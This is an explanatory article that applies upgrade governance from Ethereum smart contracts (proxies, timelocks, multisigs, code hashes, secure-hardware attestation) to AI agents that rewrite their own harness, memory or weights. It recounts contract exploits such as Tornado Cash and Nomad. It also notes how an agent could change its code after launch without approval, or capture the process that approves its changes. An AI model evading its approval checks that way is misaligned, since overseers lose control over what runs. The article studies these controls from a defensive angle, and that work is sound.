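# Change control for self-modifying AI agents, modelled on upgradeable smart contracts

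## How smart contracts and AI agents change after release

Change control means deciding who may alter a system already in use, what they must check beforehand, what record they leave and how they can undo the change. Two newer kinds of software, smart contracts and AI agents, make this unusually hard. A smart contract is a program stored and run on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly. It often holds its users' money, and whoever can replace its code can usually take that money. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Some agents can now rewrite their own instructions, memory, code or weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds), so an agent may have changed since it was tested.

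Blockchain projects have years of experience changing live code under public rules, including public failures. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He et al., 2025) lists 37 security incidents that arose from contract upgrades and involved more than $400 million. Whether the methods these projects developed suit AI agents depends first on how each kind of system changes.

### Fixed code behind a fixed address

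On Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs smart contracts, a developer releases a contract by publishing its compiled code, or bytecode, at a new address. Every participating computer holds a copy, and Ethereum offers no ordinary way to edit the code after release. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a little-used exception that let developers destroy a contract and put new code at the same address, but erased all its stored data. Because the code is normally fixed, users can rely on the rules they signed up to, but developers can't correct bugs in place. They can deploy a corrected contract at a new address and copy the data across, but then every user, and every other program that deals with the contract, has to switch to the new address.

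Developers usually get around this with the proxy pattern, which splits one contract into two. The proxy is the fixed address that users deal with, and it holds their data and money. The implementation is the replaceable code, which the proxy runs using an Ethereum instruction called delegatecall. When contract A makes an ordinary call to contract B, B's code runs on B's data. Palladino, a lead developer at the contract-library company OpenZeppelin, explains that with delegatecall, B's code reads and writes A's data instead.

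In a savings service built this way, a user sends a withdrawal request to the proxy. The first four bytes of the request identify the function the user wants. The proxy doesn't have that function, so it runs its fallback function, which handles requests that match no other function. The fallback function looks up the implementation's address in the proxy's storage and passes the request on by delegatecall. The implementation's withdrawal code then runs, but it checks and reduces the balance stored in the proxy, and the money leaves from the proxy.

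The proxy stores the implementation's address, and Ethereum's guide *Upgrading smart contracts* describes an upgrade as changing that address. From then on, every request runs different code on the same balances, without users having to do anything. Neither contract's code has changed, so both are still technically immutable, but the new implementation now sets the rules for anyone with savings in the proxy.

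The account or contract that may change the entry is the upgrade admin, and the proxy must check that nobody else can change it. Li and colleagues scanned about 60 million Ethereum contracts and found 15 upgradeable ones without a proper check, which potentially let anyone upgrade them. New code must also be compatible with old data. Storage is a row of numbered slots, and code written to find one variable in a slot will misread a different one stored there. *Proxion* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the Audius project in which the proxy and implementation used the same slot for different purposes, and attackers exploited the clash to take control of the project's governance contracts. Ethereum's *ERC-1967* standard now reserves particular slots for the addresses of the implementation and the admin. It also recommends that any function that changes these addresses emit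 an event, a public log entry, so that outsiders can watch for upgrades.

Some upgradeable contracts keep the upgrade function in the proxy. Others, which follow the UUPS standard, put it in the implementation, so each upgrade can also change the rules for the next one. If a new implementation leaves the function out, nobody can upgrade the contract again.

### An upgrade from proposal to execution

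Suppose a lending service wants to correct a mistake in how it calculates interest, and has a fairly full set of safeguards.

1. A developer writes the corrected implementation and deploys it as a new contract. Nothing changes for users yet, because the proxy still holds the old address.
2. A proposer submits the change for approval. The proposal names the proxy, the new implementation's address and any set-up step that has to run at the moment of the switch.
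3. Approvers accept or reject it. They may hold keys to a multisig, a wallet that acts only when a set number of its key holders have signed (four of seven, say). Or they may hold a governance token, a tradable token whose holders vote in proportion to their holdings.
4. If they accept, the change goes into a timelock, a contract that forces a waiting period between approval and execution. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money in the meantime. The time they have for this is the exit window. A guardian, a party with a narrow emergency power, may be able to cancel the change while it waits.
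5. Once the period is over, an executor sends the transaction that triggers the timelock, and the timelock calls the upgrade function. That function checks that the call comes from the upgrade admin, which in this arrangement is the timelock itself. It then replaces the stored address.

In OpenZeppelin's standard code, one function swaps the implementation, writes an "Upgraded" event to the log, and runs the set-up step if there is one.

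Only the first and last steps of an upgrade are technically necessary. *Specification is Law* (2022), a design for safer upgrades, describes them as two transactions. The first creates the new implementation. The second calls "upgrade" on the proxy, and only a single authorised address may send it. OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern* allows the admin to be one ordinary address, a multisig or a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members typically govern by votes on the blockchain). If the admin is one ordinary address, whoever has its private key can replace the code immediately and without notice. Every upgrade has to go through the proxy's admin, and each project decides how well to guard that access.

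### How many contracts can change

*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all 50,845,833 contracts on Ethereum as of September 2022 and found that 7,241,339 of them, or 14.2%, were proxies. The method searched transaction records for contracts that had forwarded a request by delegatecall, so it found only proxies that somebody had used.

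Not all proxy contracts are upgradeable. Many are forwarders, whose target never changes, and developers use them to make cheap copies of one contract. In a sample of 385 proxies classified by hand, 124 (32.2%) allowed upgrades.

That figure is best read as the share of distinct uses of proxies that involve upgradeable ones, about a third, and not as a share of all proxies. The researchers sorted the 7.2 million proxies into 79,171 "usage contexts", each a set of similar proxies that one party had deployed for one purpose, and sampled from a list with one proxy per context. A contract that creates a million copies therefore counts the same as a proxy somebody deployed once by hand. This tilts the sample heavily towards small projects. Proxies that developers deployed directly make up 39% of the contexts but only 0.69% of the proxies.

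Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, found that 3% of 44 million contracts, about 1.3 million, were upgradeable proxies, using data up to mid-2023. Their figure leaves out forwarders and includes only proxies that match known patterns, because they searched the contracts themselves for code patterns and for the storage slots that published standards prescribe. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at past transactions instead, so their 14.2% includes only proxies that had been used, but it counts both forwarders and upgradeable proxies.

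A third count helps to reconcile them. Chen and colleagues ran contracts in a simulator, which also detects proxies that nobody has ever used, and classed 54.2% of the 36 million contracts live in October 2023 as proxies. But 89% of these have the target's address fixed in their code and can never be upgraded. The rest, some 2.1 million or about 6% of live contracts, keep the address in storage. An admin also needs a function that changes the address, so 6% is an upper limit, and the share of Ethereum contracts that can be upgraded is a few per cent.

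Far fewer contracts have been upgraded than could be. Qasse and colleagues used nine kinds of log event to trace upgrades and found 4,397 upgraded contracts, 0.34% of the upgradeable proxies in their study. Chen and colleagues, who read the history of the storage slots instead, found 51,925. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found 583 among 57,118 proxies with published source code. Wang and colleagues found the highest rate, with 83,085 of 830,387 upgradeable contracts, or about 10%, having changed their code. Their study covered both Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain and included designs other than the standard proxy. Many of the changed contracts were copies that changed together, and the 83,085 contracts went through only 20,902 distinct sequences of versions.

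Most contracts on Ethereum are rarely used, so the number of proxies understates how much depends on them. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that over 20% of transactions in 2022 involved a proxy of either kind.

### What an agent can change about itself

An agent's behaviour comes from a language model and a harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory, control flow and evaluation. It has no equivalent of the single stored address in an upgradeable contract. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, harness or weights that shapes its later behaviour, and it can happen during ordinary work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples. A coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to the cookies that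 keep its user logged in. Neither change would normally be called an upgrade, but after either one, the permission granted earlier no longer matches what the agent can do.

A simple proxy always has one identifiable current implementation. By contrast, a running agent can create a modified successor, keep several successors going at once, merge their changes and later return to an earlier version, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. If each successor receives a fresh copy of the original's permissions, their combined spending limit and weight in any approval multiply as well.

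*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts what can change in a long-running agent into five layers. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1. Tallam chose them to illustrate the argument rather than measuring them.

| Layer | What it contains | How visible | How reversible | What overseers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model's weights and general abilities | Only through behaviour (0.25) | 0.02 | Evaluate from outside |
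| Post-training alignment | Trained-in defaults, such as when to refuse a request | Only through behaviour (0.40) | 0.20 | Run safety evaluations on the model |
| Self-narrative | Files that set out the agent's role and character | High (1.00) | 0.95 | Compare versions, approve, revert |
| Memory | Stored experience, and the means of deciding what to store | Medium (0.55) | 0.35 | Inspect contents, review what the agent tends to keep |
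| Weights and adapters | Changes to the model itself during use, including small add-on sets of weights | Very low (0.15) | 0.10 | Save checkpoints, test behaviour, require outside approval |

The first two layers are in place before the agent starts work, but the other three can change while it runs. Self-narrative, or self-description, is the easiest of these to govern because it is text, and a reviewer can see exactly which words are new. Memory is harder because a reviewer can read an entry without knowing how strongly it will influence a later decision. Weights contain no text for a reviewer to read. According to Tallam, editing the self-description alters the instruction, whereas editing the weights alters the interpreter of the instruction.

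Tallam combines the scores into a "governance load" for each layer:

load = rate of change × effect on later behaviour × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

Self-description scores only 0.02, although it changes most often, because changes to it are easy to see and undo. Memory scores 0.61 and weights 0.90. Since the inputs are guesses, the ranking only reflects Tallam's reasoning and does not test it. The reversibility value for weights looks too low for at least some cases, because an operator who saved the old weights can restore them exactly, and the table lists checkpoints as a safeguard.

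The layers also affect one another. A new self-description changes what the agent notices and stores, and stored experience may later serve as training data. Undoing a change in one layer can therefore leave its effects in another. In a small experiment by Tallam, restoring an agent's old self-description brought back only part of its old behaviour.

This scheme has no row for the harness, where some of the most far-reaching self-modification takes place. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe existing self-evolving agents as limited to changing their own text files, and present a system that rewrites its source code. A harness would probably rank close to self-description for visibility on Tallam's scales, because a reviewer can compare its code line by line. But a single line of the harness can have a much larger effect than a line of self-description, because the harness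 controls which tools the agent has and what goes into its memory.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Research prototypes had already been rewriting their own code for some time. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent whose programming tasks include improving itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead.

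A run begins with an archive containing one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few working offspring. The parent reviews the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add. It is then given the proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent. The system tries the new agent on ten coding tasks and, if it looks promising, on more. If the new agent compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it. Over 80 rounds in 2025, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, while the underlying model stayed the same.

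A variant can be kept even if it does not outperform its parent, because a weak version may lead to a good one. The condition for keeping it covers only how the edit affects the agent's ability to write code. For safety, the researchers relied on measures outside the loop. They ran the agents under human oversight in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and kept the modifications traceable.

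The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change several parts of the system, including the model's weights, the archive, the method of choosing parents and the step that turns test logs into an instruction about what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that last step editable in *Hyperagents*. They argue that a fixed improvement procedure works for coding agents because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not have that effect. Their system, HyperAgents, therefore combines two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent can edit both the task agent and itself.

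The system added features to its own improvement process, including a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance. Some of these improvements carried over to new subjects, as meta agents developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were also good at producing agents that grade mathematics solutions. The model, the evaluation and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments, but the researchers also report early trials in which the system could change how it chose parents.

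These agents have fairly close parallels in smart contracts. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles a proxy whose upgrade function cannot itself be upgraded. HyperAgents is closer to the UUPS design, in which the replaceable code includes part of the upgrade mechanism. With this design, approving one change can mean approving a new way of producing all later changes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists both AI systems as part of a longer line of work that includes SICA, a coding agent that edits its entire codebase.

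### Three tests for a change process

Three tests make it possible to compare mechanisms from the two fields.

A change is auditable if people other than those who made it can establish what changed, when and on whose approval, and can confirm that the approved version is the one running. Contracts do well by this standard, but public access has limits. Anyone can fetch a contract's bytecode, but Chen and colleagues found published, human-readable source code for less than 20% of contracts. Wang and colleagues found that the main websites where people look up Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain contracts failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts.

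A change is reversible if a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, restores the system's earlier behaviour. With a proxy, a rollback takes one more upgrade, which points the proxy back at the old implementation, but it does not recover money that has left in the meantime. Some upgrades also destroy the means of reversing them. Wang and colleagues found 97 cases in which an upgrade had pointed a contract at an address with no code, and 47 more in which the new address was zero. An admin can repair this if the upgrade function is in the proxy, but not if it was in the old implementation, because the proxy can no longer reach it. For an agent, a complete rollback has to cover every layer that the change has reached.

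An approval process resists capture if it is hard for anyone to gain the power to approve changes against the interests of the people it is meant to protect. In 14 of the 37 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the upgrade introduced malicious code, with losses of $115 million. An outsider can capture a contract by stealing keys or buying votes, and an insider can do so by misusing power they already had. A self-modifying agent could also capture its own approval process if it can edit or influence the program that tests and approves its changes.

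All three tests are harder to apply to agents, mainly because a reviewer can learn less by examining an agent than by examining a contract. A contract's code is public and deterministic, meaning that the same code, stored data and request produce the same result on every computer. A reviewer can run a proposed implementation on a copy of the live data and see what it does. Reviewers still miss things they could have found, as the losses show.

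Comparing a model's old and new weights shows that the numbers differ, but gives almost no indication of what the agent will now do. The same agent may also act differently from one run to the next. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that decides to fetch outside data, writes a script to process it and hands the result to a second agent, with implications that nobody could have specified when designing the system. Whoever approves new weights has to rely on test results, which cover only a small part of what the agent will encounter in use.

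## Tying an approval to the code that runs

If an approval refers to a title, a version number or an address, whoever controls the code behind that label can replace it after the decision, and the approval carries over to code that nobody examined. An approval that names a code hash avoids this. A code hash is a short fingerprint computed from the code, often 32 bytes long, and changing any byte of the code changes the hash. With a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to write a second program with the same hash. A computer can therefore compare the approved hash with the hash of the code it is about to run, and reject a substitute without analysing what either version does.

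### The Tornado Cash takeover

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes the deposits of many users to hide where the money came from. Holders of its governance token, TORN, vote on upgrades. In 2023 each proposal was a separate small contract. Holders voted on the contract's address, and after a successful vote the governance system ran whatever code was at that address.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes how an attacker exploited this at Tornado Cash on 20 May 2023. The attacker bought TORN, the governance token, and submitted a proposal that closely imitated one the holders had already accepted, but added a function that let the attacker destroy the contract. After the holders approved it, the attacker destroyed the contract and deployed a different one at the same address. This worked because Ethereum had derived the address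 from the account that deployed the contract and that account's count of deployments, not from the code (Rekt, *Tornado Cash Governance*). The governance system had a valid approval for the address, so it ran the replacement.

The new code credited 10,000 TORN to each of a large set of addresses, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes against about 700,000 legitimate ones. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), the attacker took 483,000 TORN from the governance vault. OpenZeppelin (2023) valued the theft at about $750,000 and Fortune (2023) at more than $1 million. The attacker could not take most users' deposits, because nobody could upgrade the contracts that held them. The exception was one pool on another blockchain, Gnosis Chain.

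The attacker gave control back about a week later. They had proposed reversing most of the changes, and the proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes for and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). Any member could then execute it. Unchained noted that the attacker had voted for it with the votes they had awarded themselves. Ordinary holders could not have forced or blocked this outcome, because the attacker could outvote them all.

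A careful reviewer could have found the self-destruct function. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune that DAOs needed outside audits of their proposals, although audits are expensive and slow down voting. But no review before the vote could have found the code that took over the system, because the attacker hadn't deployed it yet. Comparing hashes at execution would have exposed the switch, regardless of how closely anyone had read the proposal.

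Feichtinger and colleagues identify a wider weakness in that nothing guarantees that a proposal's description matches its code. The attacker who robbed the Beanstalk project in 2022 had described the proposal as a donation to Ukraine. A hash protects approvers from a false description only if they can connect it to code they have read. *Governance Proposal Security Across the SDLC*, by QuillAudits, Wu and Elliot, advises projects to make a proposal's data reproducible, so that voters and signers can work out for themselves what they are approving. Signers who rely on what a screen shows may approve something else, as those at the crypto exchange Bybit did in 2025.

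In March 2024, Ethereum's developers closed the route used against Tornado Cash. *SELFDESTRUCT only in same transaction*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, lets a contract erase its code only within the transaction that created it. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) reports the same danger in another DAO, whose developer could have replaced the code of the governance contract itself.

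An Ethereum address now identifies the code behind it much more reliably, but proxies remain a problem. Upgrading a proxy leaves its own code unchanged, so approving its hash is no better than approving its address. Either way, the approval extends to whatever code the proxy's admin points it to next. An approval meant to fix a program's behaviour has to cover everything the code looks up when it runs, which can be a long list for programs outside the blockchain.

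### Checking code that runs elsewhere

On Ethereum, the computers that check an approval also run the approved code. An AI agent usually runs on an ordinary server, and a contract can't verify what that server is doing. The server's operator could report a hash of the running code, but the operator may be the party the approval is supposed to restrain.

Secure hardware can help tie an approval to the code that runs. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operating system, and therefore its operator, cannot access. The processor can produce an attestation, signed evidence of what code is running there. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) presents a framework from the company Phala Network that connects attestations to smart contracts. The framework runs each application in a protected virtual machine, for example on Intel's TDX hardware.

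The measuring begins when the machine starts. The processor's TDX module hashes the firmware, the firmware hashes the kernel, and so on up to the operating system, which hashes the application's configuration before starting the application. Each step goes into a hardware register. zkSecurity (2025), a security firm that audited dstack, explains that software can add to these registers but can't reset them. An addition works roughly like this:

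new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)

The final value depends on every item and on their order, so a program that loads late can't remove the record of what loaded before it.

Approvers of an application work mainly with its compose hash, the fingerprint of its configuration file. The file specifies which containers (packaged programs) to run, a script to run before they start, and the names of the settings that may come from outside. The processor signs a statement, called a quote, that contains the register values and 64 bytes chosen by the application. The application normally puts its public key, or a hash of it, in those bytes. Without that link, an impostor could copy a genuine quote and present it with a different key.

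Two contracts list what may run. One is shared by all applications and covers the operating system and the key service. The other belongs to a single application and lists its permitted compose hashes and the hardware devices that may host it. The key service, which also runs in secure hardware, checks an application's quote against these lists and releases the application's keys only if everything matches.

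An operator can still start unlisted code, but without the keys that code can't decrypt the application's stored data or sign messages in its name. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an application whose key holders include core developers, security auditors and community representatives. The developers publish a new version and submit its hash to the application's contract. The key holders sign on the blockchain, where anyone can see who approved what. When enough have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list, and the key service starts releasing keys to machines that run the new version.

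The application keeps its identity and keys across versions, so new code can read the data that old code stored. In this respect the application's contract is similar to a proxy. But a proxy moves every user to the new code in a single transaction, whereas dstack's contract only permits the new version, which somebody still has to deploy.

Security therefore depends heavily on the key service. In its simplest form, every computer that runs the service holds a complete copy of the root key, so an intruder who breaks into one of them can derive all the other keys. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that splits the root key into shares, so that an intruder would need to compromise a set number of computers.

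Attestation identifies the compiled program that is running, but reviewers generally read the source code, and a dishonest developer or a compromised build tool could produce a program that doesn't match it. With a reproducible build, anyone can check the match by compiling the same source and comparing the resulting file, which should be identical. Because reproducible builds are often impractical for complex applications, dstack can instead compile a specified version of the source inside the secure environment and attest to the result. Neither method shows that the code is good, so someone still has to review it.

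### Lit Protocol's release flow

Lit Protocol, which manages cryptographic keys for other applications, runs its Chipotle service on dstack and publishes its procedure for releasing a new version.

1. A developer's change passes review and goes into the main branch of the code.
2. GitHub's automated build system turns the code into a container image. A tool called Sigstore signs the image and enters the signature in a public log, so that outsiders can trace the image back to the build.
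3. The configuration file refers to the image by its hash, and the build system computes the compose hash from that file.
4. An automated step proposes adding the compose hash to the list in Lit's application contract. Two of the four key holders in Lit's multisig must approve.
5. Once they have, the transaction that adds the hash goes through on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum.
6. Lit deploys the new version. The virtual machine starts and asks the key service for its keys.
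7. The key service reads the lists. If the hash is missing, it refuses, and the new version can't serve users.

An update needs both approval and deployment. Listing a hash changes nothing for users until the code is deployed, and a machine running code whose hash isn't listed has no keys.

Lit expects signers to do three things before step 4: trace the hash to an image built from reviewed code, recompute the hash on their own computers, and confirm that someone has reviewed the differences from the current release. The contract receives only signatures, so it can't verify any of these checks and would also accept approval from two signers who hadn't checked the 32-byte hash at all.

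In June 2026 Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* described all four keys as "Lit-controlled". The arrangement protects users against one stolen key or one rogue employee, but not against a decision by Lit itself. Lit suggests that customers who want that protection run their own copy of the service, with their own contract and signers. An approved change to the hosted service takes effect as soon as the signers execute it, although Phala's *Multisig and Governance* explains how to add a delay by handing an application's contract to a timelock. Old hashes stay on the list until the signers remove them.

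Lit doesn't control all the conditions for releasing keys. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* describes four:

| What the key service checks | Contract that holds the list | Who controls the list |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system image | Shared key-service contract | Phala's multisig, 2 of 3 |
| Key service's own program | Shared key-service contract | Phala's multisig, 2 of 3 |
| Compose hash | Lit's application contract | Lit's multisig, 2 of 4 |
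| Hardware device | Lit's application contract | Lit's multisig, 2 of 4 |

Lit's documentation from June 2026 listed Lit's multisig as the owner of both contracts. The current version, from November 2026, lists Phala's multisig as the owner of the shared contract and includes a command for looking up the owner on the blockchain. Lit's signers choose the application code, but they rely on Phala's signers for the operating system that measures the application and the key service that enforces the list.

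### Shade Agents

NEAR, a blockchain project, applied the same pattern to AI agents in a framework called Shade Agents. Each agent had two parts, a worker program in secure hardware and a contract on NEAR's blockchain. In the 2025 version, described in NEAR's *Key Components*, the worker sent the contract an attestation and its code hash. The contract registered the worker after checking that the hardware was genuine and the hash was on its approved list. Only a registered worker could ask for signatures on the agent's transactions, including those on other blockchains.

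The contract's owner decided which hashes to approve. NEAR suggested that developers could build a DAO vote on each new hash, or a grace period that gave users time to exit. In NEAR's template, the script that deployed the contract also approved the code hash, so developers who kept the default settings approved their own agents.

NEAR warned developers not to use this early version in production. In February, Hassall (2026) announced version 2.0 and urged them to upgrade because the earlier version had "known critical vulnerabilities". The new contract replaced the single hash with a set of measurements covering more of the system, and added a list of the individual processors on which an agent could run. For upgrades, NEAR's *Agent Contract* suggested approving the new measurements, giving operators perhaps a week to switch, and then removing the old ones.

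Version 2.0 enforced removal more directly than dstack does. Its contract checked the worker's registration each time the worker called a restricted function, so a worker whose measurements were removed from the list lost access at its next call. In dstack, an application collects its keys when it starts. Removing its hash from the list stops it from collecting them again, but a machine that is already running still has its keys.

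NEAR's *Security Considerations* notes that the owner of a Shade Agent in the reference design could still change the approved measurements and even the contract's code. It recommends making the owner a multisig and warns that the framework had not been formally audited. According to NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)*, maintenance ended after 19 April 2026, eight weeks after the release of version 2.0. That is too short a time to show whether votes or grace periods work well for AI agents. The code remains public, but teams that use it have to maintain it themselves.

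### What auditors found in dstack

Two consultants from zkSecurity examined parts of dstack in May and June 2025. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* lists 14 findings, one of high severity and seven of medium. Several concern things that could change while the compose hash stayed the same.

The clearest case involved container images, which a configuration file may refer to by a label such as "latest". The compose hash covers only the text of that file, so anyone with access to the image store can assign the label to a different image without changing the hash. The next time the machine starts, it fetches and runs the new image, and its attestation still looks valid. As with Tornado Cash, the approval is attached to a name, and the code that the name refers to can change. Referring to every image by its own hash, as Lit does, prevents this. Phala agreed to require it for production use, through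 its documentation.

Environment variables, the settings that an application receives at launch, had a similar weakness. The configuration file lists which variables are allowed, but their values arrive in a separate encrypted file. Encryption keeps the values secret but doesn't show who wrote them, and zkSecurity found that someone with access to the host server could substitute other values. The damage would depend on what the application did with them. Phala expanded its documentation and planned a way to authenticate the values. The measurement also left out two other configuration files, and Phala explained why measuring them was unnecessary.

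Another finding was that the test set-up in dstack's instructions included a key service with no upgrade policy. The hardware measured a changed configuration correctly, but the key service still released the original keys because no policy required it to check the hash. A developer who copied this set-up into production would have had genuine attestations but no control over upgrades. Phala added a warning to the documentation.

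The high-severity finding was that dstack had built its firmware in a configuration that trusted the software managing the virtual machines. A hostile operator would control that software. Phala switched to the stricter configuration.

Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) reports a critical flaw that the audit missed and that Rahul Saxena, an independent researcher, identified in January 2026. dstack's library for verifying attestations did not require a check on the identity of the component that signs them, so a verifier could have accepted evidence from an unauthorised signer. Phala fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In 2025, zkSecurity had found other checks missing from the same library and advised Phala to consider a more thorough review if it didn't switch to Intel's version.

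The hardware can also be compromised. Zhou and colleagues cite several attacks that researchers have developed against Intel's secure hardware, and acknowledge that such compromises remain difficult to detect. dstack can limit the damage by moving applications to patched machines and changing their keys, but only after someone discovers the compromise.

### What the hash leaves out

Even if the hardware is sound and the configuration refers to every image by hash, the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch, and a self-modifying agent may have changed within an hour.

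For example, an agent on dstack can save what it learns to an encrypted disk, but the compose hash doesn't cover the disk's contents. An agent with months of misleading notes has the same compose hash as one starting with an empty disk. The operator might also restore an old copy of the disk, returning the agent to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues propose a counter that increases with each important update, so that the application can recognise an outdated copy, but developers have to add it themselves. NEAR largely avoided the problem by designing Shade Agents to keep no state of their own, but that design also rules out agents that learn by remembering.

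Many agents call a language model over the internet instead of running one. The hash then covers the code that makes the call, and perhaps the name of the model, but not the weights, which are on another company's computers. If the provider replaces the model behind that name, the agent may behave differently with no change to its hash. A container image labelled "latest" has the same problem, but here the agent's operator often can't fix it, because only the provider can offer a version that stays the same.

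Running the model inside the secure environment would let the hash cover its weights, provided that the approved configuration identifies the weights file by its own hash. Large models usually need graphics processors, so the protected system must include those too. In its February 2026 update, Phala disclosed that its public verification site had displayed evidence from graphics processors without checking it cryptographically. Phala corrected the site but was still only planning a check at start-up.

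The hash also doesn't cover data that an agent fetches while running. NEAR's example agent asks two outside services for the price of ether, averages the answers and writes the result to a contract on Ethereum. Attestation can show that the approved code calculated the average, but not that either price was right. NEAR warns that even the services agents use to read a blockchain may return false information, and suggests comparing several providers or having the contract check the data. Those precautions suit prices and account balances, but an agent built on a language model may also read web pages and emails, which can influence what it does next. No contract holds a correct version of those to compare them with.

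An agent can edit its own code without triggering a new approval if it rewrites its harness inside the running machine, because the compose hash stays as it was at launch. dstack lets an application add its own events to the last hardware register, so an agent could record each edit there. But the agent's code would have to make the record, and no signer would have approved the edit. If the agent can only change its harness by submitting a new release, each edit changes the hash and goes through the same approval as any other version.

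The method therefore covers an agent's layers very unevenly:

| Layer | When the approved hash covers it | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The approved configuration identifies all the code by hash | The agent edits or adds code after launch |
| Instructions and self-description | They are in the configuration file or a container image identified by hash | They arrive as environment variables, or the agent rewrites them |
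| Memory | Only material included in the release | Anything the agent stores after launch |
| Base model, including its alignment training | The weights are part of the approved release and run in secure hardware | The agent calls a model over the internet |
| Weights or adapters changed during use | The operator submits them as a new release | The agent applies them while running |

This method is most useful for changes to a self-modifying agent's harness. Signers can read those changes, and the key service can keep an unapproved version from using the agent's keys. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine can test its variants in a sandbox without those keys, so signers need to review only the version the operator wants to deploy. For new weights, the hash proves that the approved file is running, but it doesn't help signers judge the file.

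## Finding a harmful change before it is approved

A reviewer who approves new code is predicting what it will do in the live system. Blockchain projects have often got this prediction wrong, even after professional audits and formal votes. In three of the best-documented failures, at Nomad, Audius and Ronin, the error lay in how the code interacted with stored data, so reading the code alone was a poor way to find it.

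### Nomad

Nomad ran a bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains. Users deposited tokens in a contract on one chain, and the bridge passed a message to a contract on another chain. That second contract then issued or released tokens of equal value. It had to reject any message that didn't come from a real deposit.

Nomad's contract checked each message's root, a fingerprint that stands for a batch of genuine messages, against a list of trusted roots. When a contract on Ethereum looks up a value that nobody has stored, the result is zero, so a forged message had a root of zero. The contract should have rejected it, but the list included zero as a trusted root, as Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* explains, and the contract accepted any message it had not already processed. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, traces the flaw to a code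 update of 21 June 2022, which interacted badly with an entry already in the contract's set-up data.

On 1 August 2022 someone used the flaw to withdraw money, and others copied the transaction. Within hours they had drained about $186 million. In *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, Behnke (2022) counted 960 transactions. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, and its users lost more than $100 million.

The auditing firm Quantstamp had examined Nomad's contracts that June, and says Nomad added the faulty code after the audit had begun. Tong, in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, compared the two versions of the contract and found that the audit had covered only 18.6% of the code Nomad deployed. The FTC alleges that Nomad wrote the update in response to the audit. According to Rekt's *Nomad Bridge*, the auditors had raised a similar problem and thought Nomad's team had misunderstood it. Comparing hashes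 would have shown that the deployed code was not the audited code, but would not have revealed the zero on the trusted list, because the list was stored data.

The FTC alleges that Nomad mostly tested whether the contract accepted valid messages, and left out foreseeable invalid ones. A test that submitted a forged message could have exposed the flaw even if nobody understood the cause. Months before the theft, an engineer warned the chief executive that the rush to release code was preventing proper testing.

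Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) reports that Nomad settled in December 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's proposed order requires a security programme and an outside assessment every two years. These may improve Nomad's code testing, but the theft came less than six weeks after the faulty update, so assessments that far apart would probably not catch a particular bad upgrade in time.

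### Audius

Audius is a music-streaming service whose token holders vote on changes to its contracts. Each contract has a set-up function that should run only once, because it records settings such as who controls the contract. OpenZeppelin's standard code protects this function with two flags in storage slot 0, one showing that set-up has finished and the other that it is under way. Audius had altered the standard proxy to store the admin's address in slot 0 too.

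The implementation therefore read the last two bytes of the address as its flags. Neither byte was zero, so both flags counted as true. Because set-up always appeared to be under way, the protection let anyone run the function again.

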